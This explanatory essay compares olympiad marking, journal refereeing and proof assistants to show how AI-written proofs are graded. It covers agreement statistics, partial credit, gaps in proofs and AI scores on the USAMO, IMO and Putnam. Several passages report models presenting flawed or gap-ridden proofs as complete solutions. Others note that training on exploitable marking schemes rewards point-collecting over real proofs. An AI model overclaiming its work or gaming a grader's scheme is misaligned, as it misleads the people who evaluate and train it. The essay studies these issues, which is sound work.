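# What olympiad marking, peer review and proof assistants teach about grading AI reasoning

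## What is being measured when an argument is graded?

Grading an argument means judging whether its steps establish its conclusion and, if they don't, how much credit the attempt deserves. Competitions and journals have long done this for mathematical proofs, and they have established ways to handle unfinished work, missing steps and disagreement between graders. These practices now matter to people who build and test AI systems, because language models produce long proofs and scientific derivations. Many of these tasks ask only for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare with a key, and a person or another model has to read the reasoning.

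Even when a problem has a final answer, a grader who checks only that answer can give full marks to a faulty method. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is positive. A student writes that a sum is always smallest when its two terms are equal, sets x = 4/x, gets x = 2 and answers 4. The answer is right, but the rule is false and works here only because the two terms always multiply to 4. For x + 4/x², the same rule gives about 3.17, while the true minimum is 3.

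How often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning depends on what counts as a fault. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading AI models wrote to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, but mostly in an abandoned attempt, a side remark or a number that didn't affect the result. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. One was about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge. The model argued that an amplitude falls and answered "down", which is also true of the frequency.

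Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model gave no support for it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of weakness in correct answers that a model reached by guessing, numerical search or extrapolating from a few cases. Their AI judge put between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers in this class, depending on the model. Not all of these are bad arguments. One problem asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack, because the model skipped the number theory that the problem was about. But the solution is hard to fault as a proof, since a number has only one factorisation into primes. It would score differently for soundness than for the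 intended skill, so a grader has to know which to score.

For models that are now long out of date, a correct final answer to an olympiad problem was very weak evidence of a correct proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues. Of the solutions that reached the correct final answer, only 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 and none of those from DeepSeek R1 were correct throughout.

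### Three institutions that check proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with teams of up to six from more than 100 countries. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, contestants face six problems over two days, each worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Full marks require a complete and correct proof. An incomplete proof can earn partial credit, which graders award using a marking scheme that lists what each milestone in the problem is worth. The student's team leader and the coordinators, who are graders the host country provides, then have to agree on the score. About half the contestants win a medal. The organisers set the cut-offs so that the ratio of gold to silver to bronze is roughly 1:2:3, and a single point can determine which medal a contestant gets.

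Journals rely on referees, experts who report to an editor on whether a paper is correct and worth publishing. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals. The most prestigious journals often assess importance and correctness separately. The editor first asks several senior people for a quick opinion on whether the result matters, and only then asks someone to check the proofs. Usually a single referee does the checking, because it is laborious. The interviewees said it takes eight to ten hours on average, and one remembered spending six weeks on nothing else. Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the steps the proof depends on and for anything suspicious, which one interviewee said "adds a bit of certainty". In computer science, conferences do much of the reviewing, to a fixed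 deadline.

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It gives no partial credit. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean when it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems in mathematics, in September 2026. Lean certifies the theorem as stated in its formal language. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* leaves human readers to judge whether that is the theorem anyone had in mind. The same guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and recommends its strictest checks for them.

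### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree. Validity is how far the score reflects what the grader set out to measure, which for a proof is normally whether the reasoning is sound. Grading can easily be reliable without being valid, as when a grader gives every script 7 out of 7. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states this as a small theorem and measures seven AI judges in four domains. They scored 0.945 for reliability, but only 0.319 for responsiveness to real changes in the quality they were supposed to judge.

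A program could grade the physics solutions by failing any whose final answer differs from the key, without reading the working. It would give the same solution the same verdict every time. Yeadon and colleagues calculated its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions it catches and the share of sound ones it clears, as 0.888. The best of their eight AI graders, which read the full working without a key, scored 0.844. Yet the program would catch none of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained a false step, and those are the cases that require a grader of reasoning.

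Graders can also agree because they share a mistake. While preparing their questions, Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of them and judged the official reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16. To test the effect of a bad key, they gave seven AI graders solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's wrong answer as the certified one. The share of these solutions that the graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. In 177 cases, a grader working without a key had pinpointed the first false step. The graders passed 98 of those with the false key and 2 with the true one. The false key shifted all seven graders in the same direction, so high agreement among them would not have shown that their grades were right.

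Adding graders does not fix this if they err in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges rated a sample of 50 answers more leniently than the stricter of two independent clinicians did. Human experts also share errors. Greiffenhagen's examples of famous mistakes include Alfred Kempe's supposed 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map.

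### How to put a number on agreement

Percentage agreement is the simplest statistic: the share of scripts to which two graders give the same score. Its weakness is that graders can agree often by luck, above all when nearly every script deserves the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe it as the proportion of agreement that remains once chance agreement is out of consideration:

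κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is how often the two graders agreed, and Pe is how often they would be expected to agree if each had kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two graders mark 100 proofs, of which 90 are wrong. Grader A marks every proof correctly, so A fails 90 and passes 10. Grader B fails everything without reading it. They agree on the 90 wrong proofs, so Po is 0.90, which looks high. But A fails 90% of proofs and B fails 100%, so by chance alone they would both fail a proof with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and they would never both pass one. Pe is therefore 0.90 too, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. Zero is a fair measure of B's contribution, but it doesn't show that B was the useless grader and that A made no mistakes.

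Kappa also depends on the proportion of wrong proofs among the scripts. If grader C misjudges one in ten of the sound proofs and one in ten of the wrong ones, C agrees with A on 90% of scripts whatever that proportion is. Their kappa is 0.80 when half the proofs are wrong but 0.59 when 90 in 100 are wrong, although C's error rates are the same. Comparing kappas from different sets of proofs is therefore risky.

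On a scale from 0 to 7, plain kappa has a further drawback: it treats 6 against 7 as just as bad as 0 against 7. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance:

QWK = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i and j are the two graders' scores, and N is the number of possible scores, which is 8. O is the share of scripts on which that pair of scores occurred, E is the share expected by chance, and the sums run over all pairs. The penalty for 6 against 7 is 1²/7² = 1/49, about 0.02. For 0 against 7 it is 7²/7² = 1, so one seven-point difference counts as much as 49 one-point differences. This suits olympiad marking, where a one-point difference is often a matter of taste. It also means that QWK barely falls when a grader regularly gives 7 to proofs that deserve 6.

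In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts score the 48 resulting scripts. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) for the same scores was 0.76.

The intraclass correlation measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between scripts rather than from the graders. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives its general form as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Values below 0.5 are poor, and many researchers take 0.8 or 0.9 as good. The result also depends on which of several versions is used. Suppose one grader gives three scripts 2, 4 and 6 points and another gives them 1, 3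 and 5. They never agree exactly, so their percentage agreement is zero. The "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation is a perfect 1 because it ignores a constant difference in strictness, while the "absolute agreement" version penalizes that difference and is 0.89.

A grader can be biased even when these statistics are very high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often a statistical test based on AI judges' scores finds a difference where none exists. On rating scales, the risk of this error was still high when QWK or the intraclass correlation was 0.90, and it returned to its normal level only above 0.99.

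### False passes and false fails

A grader can be wrong about a proof in two ways, and none of the agreement statistics separates them. It can accept a wrong or incomplete argument as correct (a false pass) or reject a correct and complete one (a false fail). *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives examples of both by AI graders. On a problem from the 2022 Putnam, an American university competition, an AI grader without a reference solution called a proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the grader found an inequality that fails for some of the numbers in question and gave the proof 1. False fails can occur because a model sometimes starts down a wrong path, drops it and then writes a valid proof. Human graders score the proof at the end, but the AI grader also counted the abandoned attempt and could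 give a score close to zero.

Contest medals depend on rank, so a false pass can push another student below a cut-off. A false fail takes points from a student who earned them. The harm mostly stops there, since nobody builds on a contestant's script. At a journal, a false fail usually delays the author by some months and leads to a submission elsewhere. The harm from a false pass can spread, because other mathematicians may use the theorem for years. Even so, the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed mostly accept that some mistakes will get through. They hold the author responsible, and they trust other mathematicians to find the errors in papers that matter.

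A test of an AI system has less of this protection, because few people will reread a particular answer and the model has no reputation to lose. A false pass makes the system look more capable than it is and, if the developers also train on the score, rewards the faulty argument. A false fail hides a real ability, which may be the worse error when the test is meant to warn of dangerous abilities.

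The balance also depends on how many of the proofs are wrong. Grader C, who is right nine times out of ten, passes 9 of the 10 sound proofs in the pile of 100 and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the proofs C accepts are wrong. Being stricter helps only if the grader can tell sound proofs from wrong ones. One of the AI graders that Yeadon and colleagues tested, a DeepSeek model, caught 97% of the faulty solutions but cleared fewer than 8% of the sound ones, because it flagged almost everything.

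## How much credit should an unfinished proof get?

Many olympiad scripts contain real progress but no proof. One contestant finds the key idea and runs out of time, while another writes four pages of true statements that don't lead to a proof. The graders have to give each script a whole number from 0 to 7, applying the same standard to every script on that problem. They rely on the problem's marking scheme, which also lists the mistakes they expect and how many points to deduct for each.

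### How graders write a marking scheme

At the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), an American proof contest, each problem has a captain who is responsible for its marking scheme. Evan Chen, who runs the contest and has also worked as a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), describes the procedure in *Guidance for problem captains* (2025). The captain first tries to solve the problem, then reads the official solutions and any available student scripts. For each known route to a proof, the captain lists the main milestones and the weaker versions of them that students might reach. The list also includes claims that students may guess without proving and likely errors in otherwise complete solutions.

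Next the captain tries the draft on randomly chosen scripts and adds whatever is missing. The captain sets the point values last, and Chen recommends discussing them with the other graders, because the schemes for all six problems should be about equally generous. The contest is on a weekend, the graders discuss drafts until Wednesday, and the scheme has to be ready by Friday.

At the IMO, each problem has its own team of coordinators, who draft its marking scheme, as Taylor (2012) explains in *Comparisons of the IMO and IOI*. The team's captain presents the scheme to the Jury, the assembly of team leaders, which debates it until there is a consensus. According to *Contest Rules FAQs*, a page on Chen's website, the IMO sets its schemes before the exam, so the coordinators have to predict what contestants will write.

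No marking scheme covers every script, and Chen advises captains not to try to write one that does. If a student finds an entirely new solution or makes a bizarre mistake, the captain decides the score personally, so that one person scores all the odd cases on a problem consistently. When a problem has several known solutions, each has its own list of items. Graders usually take the highest score that any one list allows, and they never add points from different lists.

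A scheme can also be too rigid. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind MathArena, a platform for testing AI models on mathematics, had a language model draft schemes for grading proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The model drafted them from several reference solutions. Some drafts gave no credit for minor variations on a valid approach, and the team had to rewrite large parts of most of them. Even after these rewrites, small flaws in the wording often misled the AI graders and caused many of their disagreements with human graders.

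### Solved or not solved

Before choosing a number, an olympiad grader decides whether the student has essentially solved the problem. A script with all the main ideas starts from 7 and loses points for its faults. A script that lacks at least one main idea starts from 0 and earns points for progress. At the USAMO the scores have roughly these meanings, according to *Contest Rules FAQs*:

| Score | Meaning |
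|---|---|
| 7 | Solved |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake, away from the centre of the argument |
| 3 or 4 | Rare |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases, routine work, or just a lot of writing |

Graders mostly reserve scores of 3 and 4 for two-part problems and for scripts where they can't tell whether the student has essentially solved the problem. Style doesn't affect the score, although graders won't give points for an argument they can't understand.

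Olympiad marking leaves out the middle scores so that a contestant's total shows how many problems they solved. If unfinished work never earns more than 2 points, the total is about seven times the number of solved problems, plus what Chen calls "pocket change". Chen wants to avoid a result in which Alice solves one problem for 7 points and loses to Bob, who solved none but collected more than 7 points for unfinished work.

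To keep the two classes apart, graders often don't just add up the points for each part of a proof. Under a rule they call "2 + 2 = 7", either half of a proof is worth 2 points alone, and both together are worth 7. Chen has also seen 1 + 1 = 7 and 3 + 5 = 7. If a problem has several easy starting observations, a student who makes all of them may get the points for only the best one. Similarly, graders may apply only the largest deduction. They can also deduct a point when a finished proof omits an easy step, but give no points for that step in an unfinished proof. A common example is the base case of an induction, where the student checks the first number before arguing from each number to the next.

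Even when a marking scheme adds up points for separate steps, the score can jump when the proof is completed. For a hard geometry problem at USEMO 2020, graders gave 1 point for each of two steps and 2 points for a third, and added them up. But those three steps and a final remark that earns no points on its own make a full proof, which gets 7 points rather than 4. A student who is missing only one of the 1-point steps has 3 points and would gain 4 by adding it.

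The Putnam competition for university students has 12 problems worth 10 points each. Its graders also avoid the middle of the scale, mostly giving 0, 1 or 2 for an unfinished solution and 8, 9 or 10 for one that is essentially complete. *The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, a table of results for 2010, lists contestants with totals of 3, 4 and 8, but none with 5, 6 or 7. Under this marking, a contestant can reach 8 with one nearly perfect solution, but a total of 6 normally takes at least three unfinished ones.

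Some people who grade AI proofs use an even wider gap. In one prompt that Ospanov and colleagues gave to AI graders, the scoring guidelines skip from 6 to 1. A proof needs a sound core argument to get 6, and an unfinished one gets 1 only for substantial progress that the marking scheme explicitly mentions.

Chen argues in the blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024) that the IMO has moved towards giving more partial credit. More of its marking schemes now divide the 7 points into parts and add up the parts a student has earned. The scheme for Problem 2 in 2018, for example, gave a point for proving that none of the numbers in a sequence could be zero. As far as Chen knows, the IMO's schemes aren't really available to the public, so outsiders can't easily check how common this has become. Chen also considers American graders among the strictest about partial credit, so an unfinished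 proof that gets 1 point at the USAMO might get more at the IMO.

### A published scheme at work

Problem 2 at USEMO 2021 is to find every positive integer n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. For example, 4 works because 2⁴ − 1 = 15 has four divisors: 1, 3, 5 and 15. The solutions are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32.

One official solution starts by writing n as 2ᵏ times an odd number m. Repeatedly factoring a difference of squares then gives

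2ⁿ − 1 = (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ + 1)(2²ᵐ + 1)(2⁴ᵐ + 1)…

with k + 1 factors in all. No two of these factors share a prime, so multiplying their numbers of divisors gives the number of divisors of 2ⁿ − 1, which is supposed to be n. Only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. If none of the factors were a square, each would have an even number of divisors, and n would be divisible by 2 at least k + 1 times. But n is divisible by 2 only k times, so one of the factors must be a square.

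The next step is to show which factors can be squares. A number of the form 2ʳ − 1 is a square only when r = 1, and 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3, so m is 1 or 3. The last step is to check those two cases. If m is 1, then n is a power of 2, and it works only as long as the factors 3, 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and so on are all prime. The next factor, 4,294,967,297, is not prime, so no power of 2 above 32 works. If m is 3, only n = 6 works.

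These are the main items in the scheme for this solution, as Chen reprints it:

| What the student did | Points |
|---|---|
| Gave the correct list of values | 0 |
| Wrote down the factorisation | 0 |
| Proved that one of the factors is a square | 2 |
| Proved that m is 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Gave a complete solution | 7 |
| Never mentioned that all the listed values work | −1 |
| Claimed that every power of 2 works | −1 |
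| Gave no proof, or a wrong one, of which factors can be squares | −1 |

None of the items add up. An unfinished script gets its highest positive item, and a complete one gets 7 minus its largest deduction.

Suppose a student proves that one factor is a square, deduces that m is 1 or 3, and then runs out of time. The student has earned the 2-point and 3-point items but scores 3. If the points were added, the score would be 5, the same as for a solved problem with a small gap, even though the student hasn't worked out which values of n are possible. Scores in the middle of the scale, like this 3, are rare.

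Another student gives a complete solution with two faults. The student never mentions that all seven values work, and states without proof that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3. Each fault carries a 1-point deduction, but only the largest deduction counts, so the student gets 6 rather than 5. The captain decides for each problem whether to add deductions. On one problem at USEMO 2019, graders did add them, so a student with two such faults would have lost 2 points.

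The scheme also gives no points for some correct work. A contestant who guesses all seven values gets nothing for them, and neither would an AI model that found them by computer search, because the difficulty lies in proving that there are no others. Students get nothing for showing that odd values of n above 1 fail. A student who finishes the proof may cite Mihăilescu's theorem, a deep result about consecutive perfect powers, for the necessary step of showing which factors can be squares. But on the other official route, a student who only writes down a consequence of Zsigmondy's theorem, which is about the prime factors of numbers like 2ⁿ − 1, gets 0.

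### Should a scheme be strict?

Chen objects to generous schemes because they change what contestants try to do. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it gives a contestant a reason to do something other than solve as many problems as possible. The exact number of points matters because the scores from six problems are added together, and because the contest comes back every year with similar schemes, so students and coaches learn what earned points last time. In a one-off contest with a single problem, graders would only need to put the scripts in the right order.

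Chen gives several examples of how contestants can exploit an additive scheme. Many problems ask them to "find all" numbers with some property, and these often split into an easy half and a hard half. A contestant who knows this can earn points by writing up the easy half. A newcomer who doesn't expect to solve anything can work through n = 1, n = 2 and so on, with no plan for a general proof. An experienced contestant who doubts they can solve the hardest problem of the day can search it for small observations that might be on the scheme. When Chen saw the 1-point item from 2018, his first thought as a coach was that he would have to tell his students about it. He used to favour publishing the IMO's schemes and now hesitates, though he still publishes USEMO's in full because he doesn't think they are exploitable.

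For the same reason, USEMO graders try not to give points for just naming a theorem. An item such as "1 point for mentioning theorem Z" would encourage students to list every theorem that might be relevant, so Chen advises captains to give the point for applying the theorem to a particular object in the problem and drawing a particular conclusion from it.

Abandoned computation is a harder case, because the student may have done a lot of correct work. Students can often turn a geometry problem into algebra by giving every point coordinates. Chen imagines one student who sees that the algebra would be too long to finish and drops the idea, and another who starts calculating, gives up after five pages and writes that the result follows by simplifying. If graders gave points for the setup, the student with the worse judgement would score higher. Coaches would then have to teach students to write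 down setups they had no hope of finishing. The IMO has long avoided this problem. Taylor noted in 2012 that a correct solution by coordinates could get 7 points while an unfinished one might not be eligible for any.

Chen draws on his own experience as a coach and grader, so he doesn't establish how many contestants behave this way or how often it decides a medal. But the incentive is clear, because four single points on problems a student hasn't solved are worth more than half a solved problem and may take much less time to earn. Training a model on scores from a marking scheme creates the same incentive over thousands of proofs.

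The usual objection to strict schemes is that they discourage weaker contestants, who can work for nine hours over two days, make real progress on several problems and score almost no points. Chen is therefore willing to tolerate some easy points on Problems 1 and 4, which are meant to be the most accessible of each day. He would rather add a fourth problem to each day, so that there are two easy ones and beginners have more chances to solve a problem completely.

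Strict schemes also lose information about everyone who didn't solve a problem. On the Putnam, an extreme case, the median score is typically zero, according to MIT's *Putnam Competition* page. WashU's *Math team ranks 16th out of 431 in Putnam Competition* reports that 2,279 of the 3,640 contestants scored zero in 2006. This is largely because the problems are very hard, but the graders' reluctance to reward fragments adds to it. The results don't distinguish a student who nearly had a proof but got 0 from one who handed in blank pages.

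Even on a strict scale, the marking scheme affects the ranking. According to Joseph Gallian's history of the Putnam, contestants who scored 1 in 2006 shared an average rank of 1,266.5, while those who scored 0 shared an average rank of 2,501. A captain who decided that some observation was worth 1 point rather than 0 could therefore move a student up by more than 1,200 places. Strict marking protects the order at the top, where contestants differ by whole problems, but the order near the bottom still depends on very small marking decisions.

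This drawback seems acceptable in a contest that mainly has to choose medallists, but it matters more in a test of AI models on problems that none of them can solve yet. If every model gets 0, researchers can't tell which one is closest or whether a new version has improved. Partial credit can show progress earlier, provided the items on the marking scheme are steps towards a proof.

### How AI proofs have scored

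For *Proof or Bluff?*, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading language models on the six problems of the March 2025 USAMO within hours of the contest. Human experts scored each proof out of 7. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the best model released before the contest got just under 5%, or about 2 points out of 42. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released around the same time as the contest, got about a quarter. The models often called a crucial step obvious or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases held in general, but they nearly always presented the result as a full solution. Under the olympiad rules, a script with a fault like this at its centre gets 0 to 2 points, however much correct mathematics surrounds it.

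Four months later, two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems under contest time limits, for 35 points out of 42. Its proofs were graded by former IMO medallists rather than by the IMO. A Google DeepMind system got the same score, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that official coordinators marked its work by the same criteria as the students'. Both systems solved five problems completely and scored nothing on the sixth, so neither total depended on how generously the graders treated unfinished work.

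Complete proofs can still be hard to mark. A comment on those results, *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, explains that a clean proof along the expected lines takes little time to mark. With a messy and unusual proof, the coordinators must work out whether it is valid, and if part is missing, they need a standard way to judge how large the gap is. The comment calls the style of OpenAI's proofs weird. Both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could check them.

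At the Putnam in December 2025, the official graders marked AI solutions with the same schemes they used for students. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a DeepSeek model, running in a system that repeatedly checks and revises its proofs, scored 86%. That would have put it among the top three human contestants. The graders knew that an AI had written the solutions, but not which one. They marked the AI solutions in the second round of grading, when they re-examine the best students' work.

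By the March 2026 USAMO, the best AI scores were close to full marks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 95.2%, against 74.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 47.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 98.2%. The MathArena team had three AI models grade the proofs, then reviewed the solutions by hand. Two of the problems were in geometry, and many models used pages of algebra to try to solve them. The reviewers assumed that the AI graders had found all the relevant faults in these solutions, and concentrated on penalising the same fault equally in every script. The scores on those two problems therefore depend more on the AI graders than the scores on the other problems do.

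The reviewers also noticed large differences in the writing, which the 7-point scale mostly ignores. They found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow. One Qwen model's proofs were often so short that they left out important details, and GLM 5's contained long paragraphs that were hard to follow. Under the usual rules, graders can deduct points for a missing detail, but not for a tiring paragraph they manage to understand.

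In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported the first perfect scores by AI models at the IMO. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems for 42 points. Huawei's Celia also got full marks, according to NDTV, as did 7 of the 666 human contestants. GMA Network reported that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam.

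*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test of five models on the same problems, with a stricter marking rule. A proof got 7 only if it was complete, and 0 if any step it relied on was unproved. A model that had not written the proof audited each attempt, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed every problem. GLM 5.2 got 20.7 points in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, a framework for running models on long tasks. The weaker models failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs across the two setups.

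Under the IMO's rules, partial credit for unfinished proofs can decide a medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that NVIDIA entered in 2026. Official graders gave it 7 points on each of four problems and 1 point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30. The gold cut-off was 29, so without those two single points it would have had 28 and won silver. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 also solved four problems in 2024, but they got no points on the other two and missed gold by one point.

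NVIDIA's developers let the system keep working after the contest, and it eventually wrote a better attempt at Problem 6. Moshkov and colleagues asked a panel of independent mathematicians to grade it without the official marking scheme. The panel gave it 4 points, a score that olympiad graders seldom use. Under the official scheme, coordinators might have treated the problem as unsolved and given the attempt 2 points or fewer.

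## When does a missing step count against a proof?

Olympiad graders can take points off for a gap, but nobody objects to every omitted step, because any proof short enough to read omits some. David Hilbert's strict definition, about a century old, allows no omissions. It defines a proof as a list of formal statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article that met this definition.

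*Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) quotes a softer standard from Saunders Mac Lane, that a proof is rigorous when it "is (or could be) written out" as formal inferences from the axioms of set theory. Ordinary proofs differ greatly from formal ones, so they usually qualify only if they "could be" written out this way. A grader who finds a step missing has to judge whether someone could write it out, and whether the author should have.

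### Why authors leave gaps on purpose

The philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes three kinds of gap in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003). A gap is enthymematic if the author worked through the steps but left them out of the written proof (an enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise). It is untraversed if the author never checked the steps in detail, perhaps because they looked like a routine calculation. It is inferential if the argument the author had in mind doesn't work. Nobody leaves an inferential gap on purpose, but Fallis argues that mathematicians deliberately leave steps unwritten, and sometimes even unchecked, and that their colleagues accept both.

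When an author writes "it follows that" and skips the step, a reader can't tell from the text whether the author worked it out, guessed or made a mistake.

Authors have good reasons to omit steps. Inglis and Alcock point out in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that a strict formal derivation would be impractically long. The details can also bury the idea. Authors also skip what their field already accepts. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) quotes William Thurston on learning this as a graduate student at Berkeley. People in a field use certain theorems and techniques without proving them, and some of these may have no written source. Thurston was suspicious at first, but found that when he asked, people could explain the idea or send him to someone who could.

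Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee and concluded, in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, that refereeing reduces the number of certain intentional gaps in print. This can happen when a referee who can't see why a step holds asks the author to write it out. An author who had never checked the step then has to do so. But the referees Greiffenhagen describes seldom read line by line, so they may never ask about a gap that looks harmless.

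### Four faults in one short proof

Whether an omission matters depends on what is missing. Take the claim that n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) is never a perfect square when n is greater than 1. Here is a proof in three sentences:

Let p be the largest prime up to n. Then p occurs exactly once as a factor of n!, so n! is not a square.

For n = 10, the prime is 7. It occurs once in 10!, because the next multiple of 7 is 14.

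**A routine step is missing.** The last sentence doesn't explain why a prime can't appear exactly once in the factorization of a square. The reason is that every prime there appears an even number of times. Anyone who reads proofs regularly will supply this without noticing, and hardly any grader would want it written out.

**A true but hard step is missing.** The second sentence needs 2p to be larger than n, since otherwise 2p would also be one of the numbers multiplied and would contribute another factor of p. This is true because there is always a prime above n/2 and no larger than n. But that fact is essentially Bertrand's postulate, which Pafnuty Chebyshev proved only in the mid-19th century. Every sentence of the short proof is true, but the author has skipped nearly all of the difficulty. The author could fix the gap in one line by naming the postulate, but proving it would take several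 pages. From the proof alone, a grader can't tell whether the author had the postulate in mind or didn't notice that anything was needed.

**A step is false.** Suppose the author uses 3 in place of the largest prime and writes that 3 occurs exactly once in n!. This is true for n = 3, 4 and 5, but 6! contains 3 twice, once from 3 and once from 6. The theorem is still true, but adding detail won't fix this argument, and the author has to choose a different prime. To reject the step, the grader needs only one counterexample and doesn't have to decide what a reader could be expected to know.

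**A cited theorem may not imply the claim.** Now suppose the author justifies the second sentence by the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among large numbers. That theorem guarantees a prime between n/2 and n once n is large enough, but it doesn't specify how large, so it doesn't cover every n. The theorem is real and the author's claim is true, but a grader who recognises the name will miss the gap unless they compare what the theorem states with what the proof needs. Bertrand's postulate fills this gap. In a research paper there may be no such theorem, and the citation may conceal a missing proof of unknown length.

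Graders therefore need to estimate how hard a flaw would be to repair, as well as judge whether each step is true. According to Scientific American, the graders of First Proof, a test of AI models on research problems, treated a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. How easy a flaw is to patch still depends on who is patching it.

### Do mathematicians agree about gaps?

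Weber watched eight mathematicians at one university judge short number theory proofs while thinking aloud. All were active researchers, though none specialised in number theory. Weber told them that students had written four of the arguments and that the other four were the kind a mathematician might send to an expository journal. Most participants ran out of time before reaching the last two arguments.

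All eight rejected the three arguments with clear errors. One of these was meant to show that infinitely many primes, such as 5 and 13, leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The theorem is true, but the proof relies on the claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. A counterexample is 9, since its only prime factor is 3.

The mathematicians disagreed mainly over an argument that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The student writes n² as n·n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n, without giving the reason, which is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Five mathematicians called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned. All eight had noticed the missing reason, but they were unsure whether the course had covered it. One pointed out that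 the exercise would be silly if it had, because the conclusion follows immediately from that theorem.

Inglis and Alcock found a similar pattern when 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University read six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but 18 first-year students did not. The mathematicians split six to six on whether a proof involving the number e and logarithms was valid. One couldn't tell which definitions the author was using, and another thought the proof was "probably valid" but relied on many hidden assumptions.

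Inglis and Alcock saw two possible explanations for such splits. Some readers may have missed a problem that others spotted, in which case a short conversation should lead them to agree. Or all the readers may have noticed the problem but disagree about whether it matters.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge an argument in undergraduate calculus, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the experimenters gave those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it, most still accepted it.

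This suggests that most of those who accepted the argument had a different standard and hadn't just overlooked something. It isn't conclusive, because people also defend verdicts they have already given. Nor does anyone know exactly how much of the disagreement comes from oversights and how much from different standards. Oversight played no part in Weber's divisibility example and seems to have played a minor part in the calculus experiment. But these proofs were all short, and Weber's participants spent at most 20 minutes on any of them. Oversights could easily cause much more of the disagreement over an 80-page paper.

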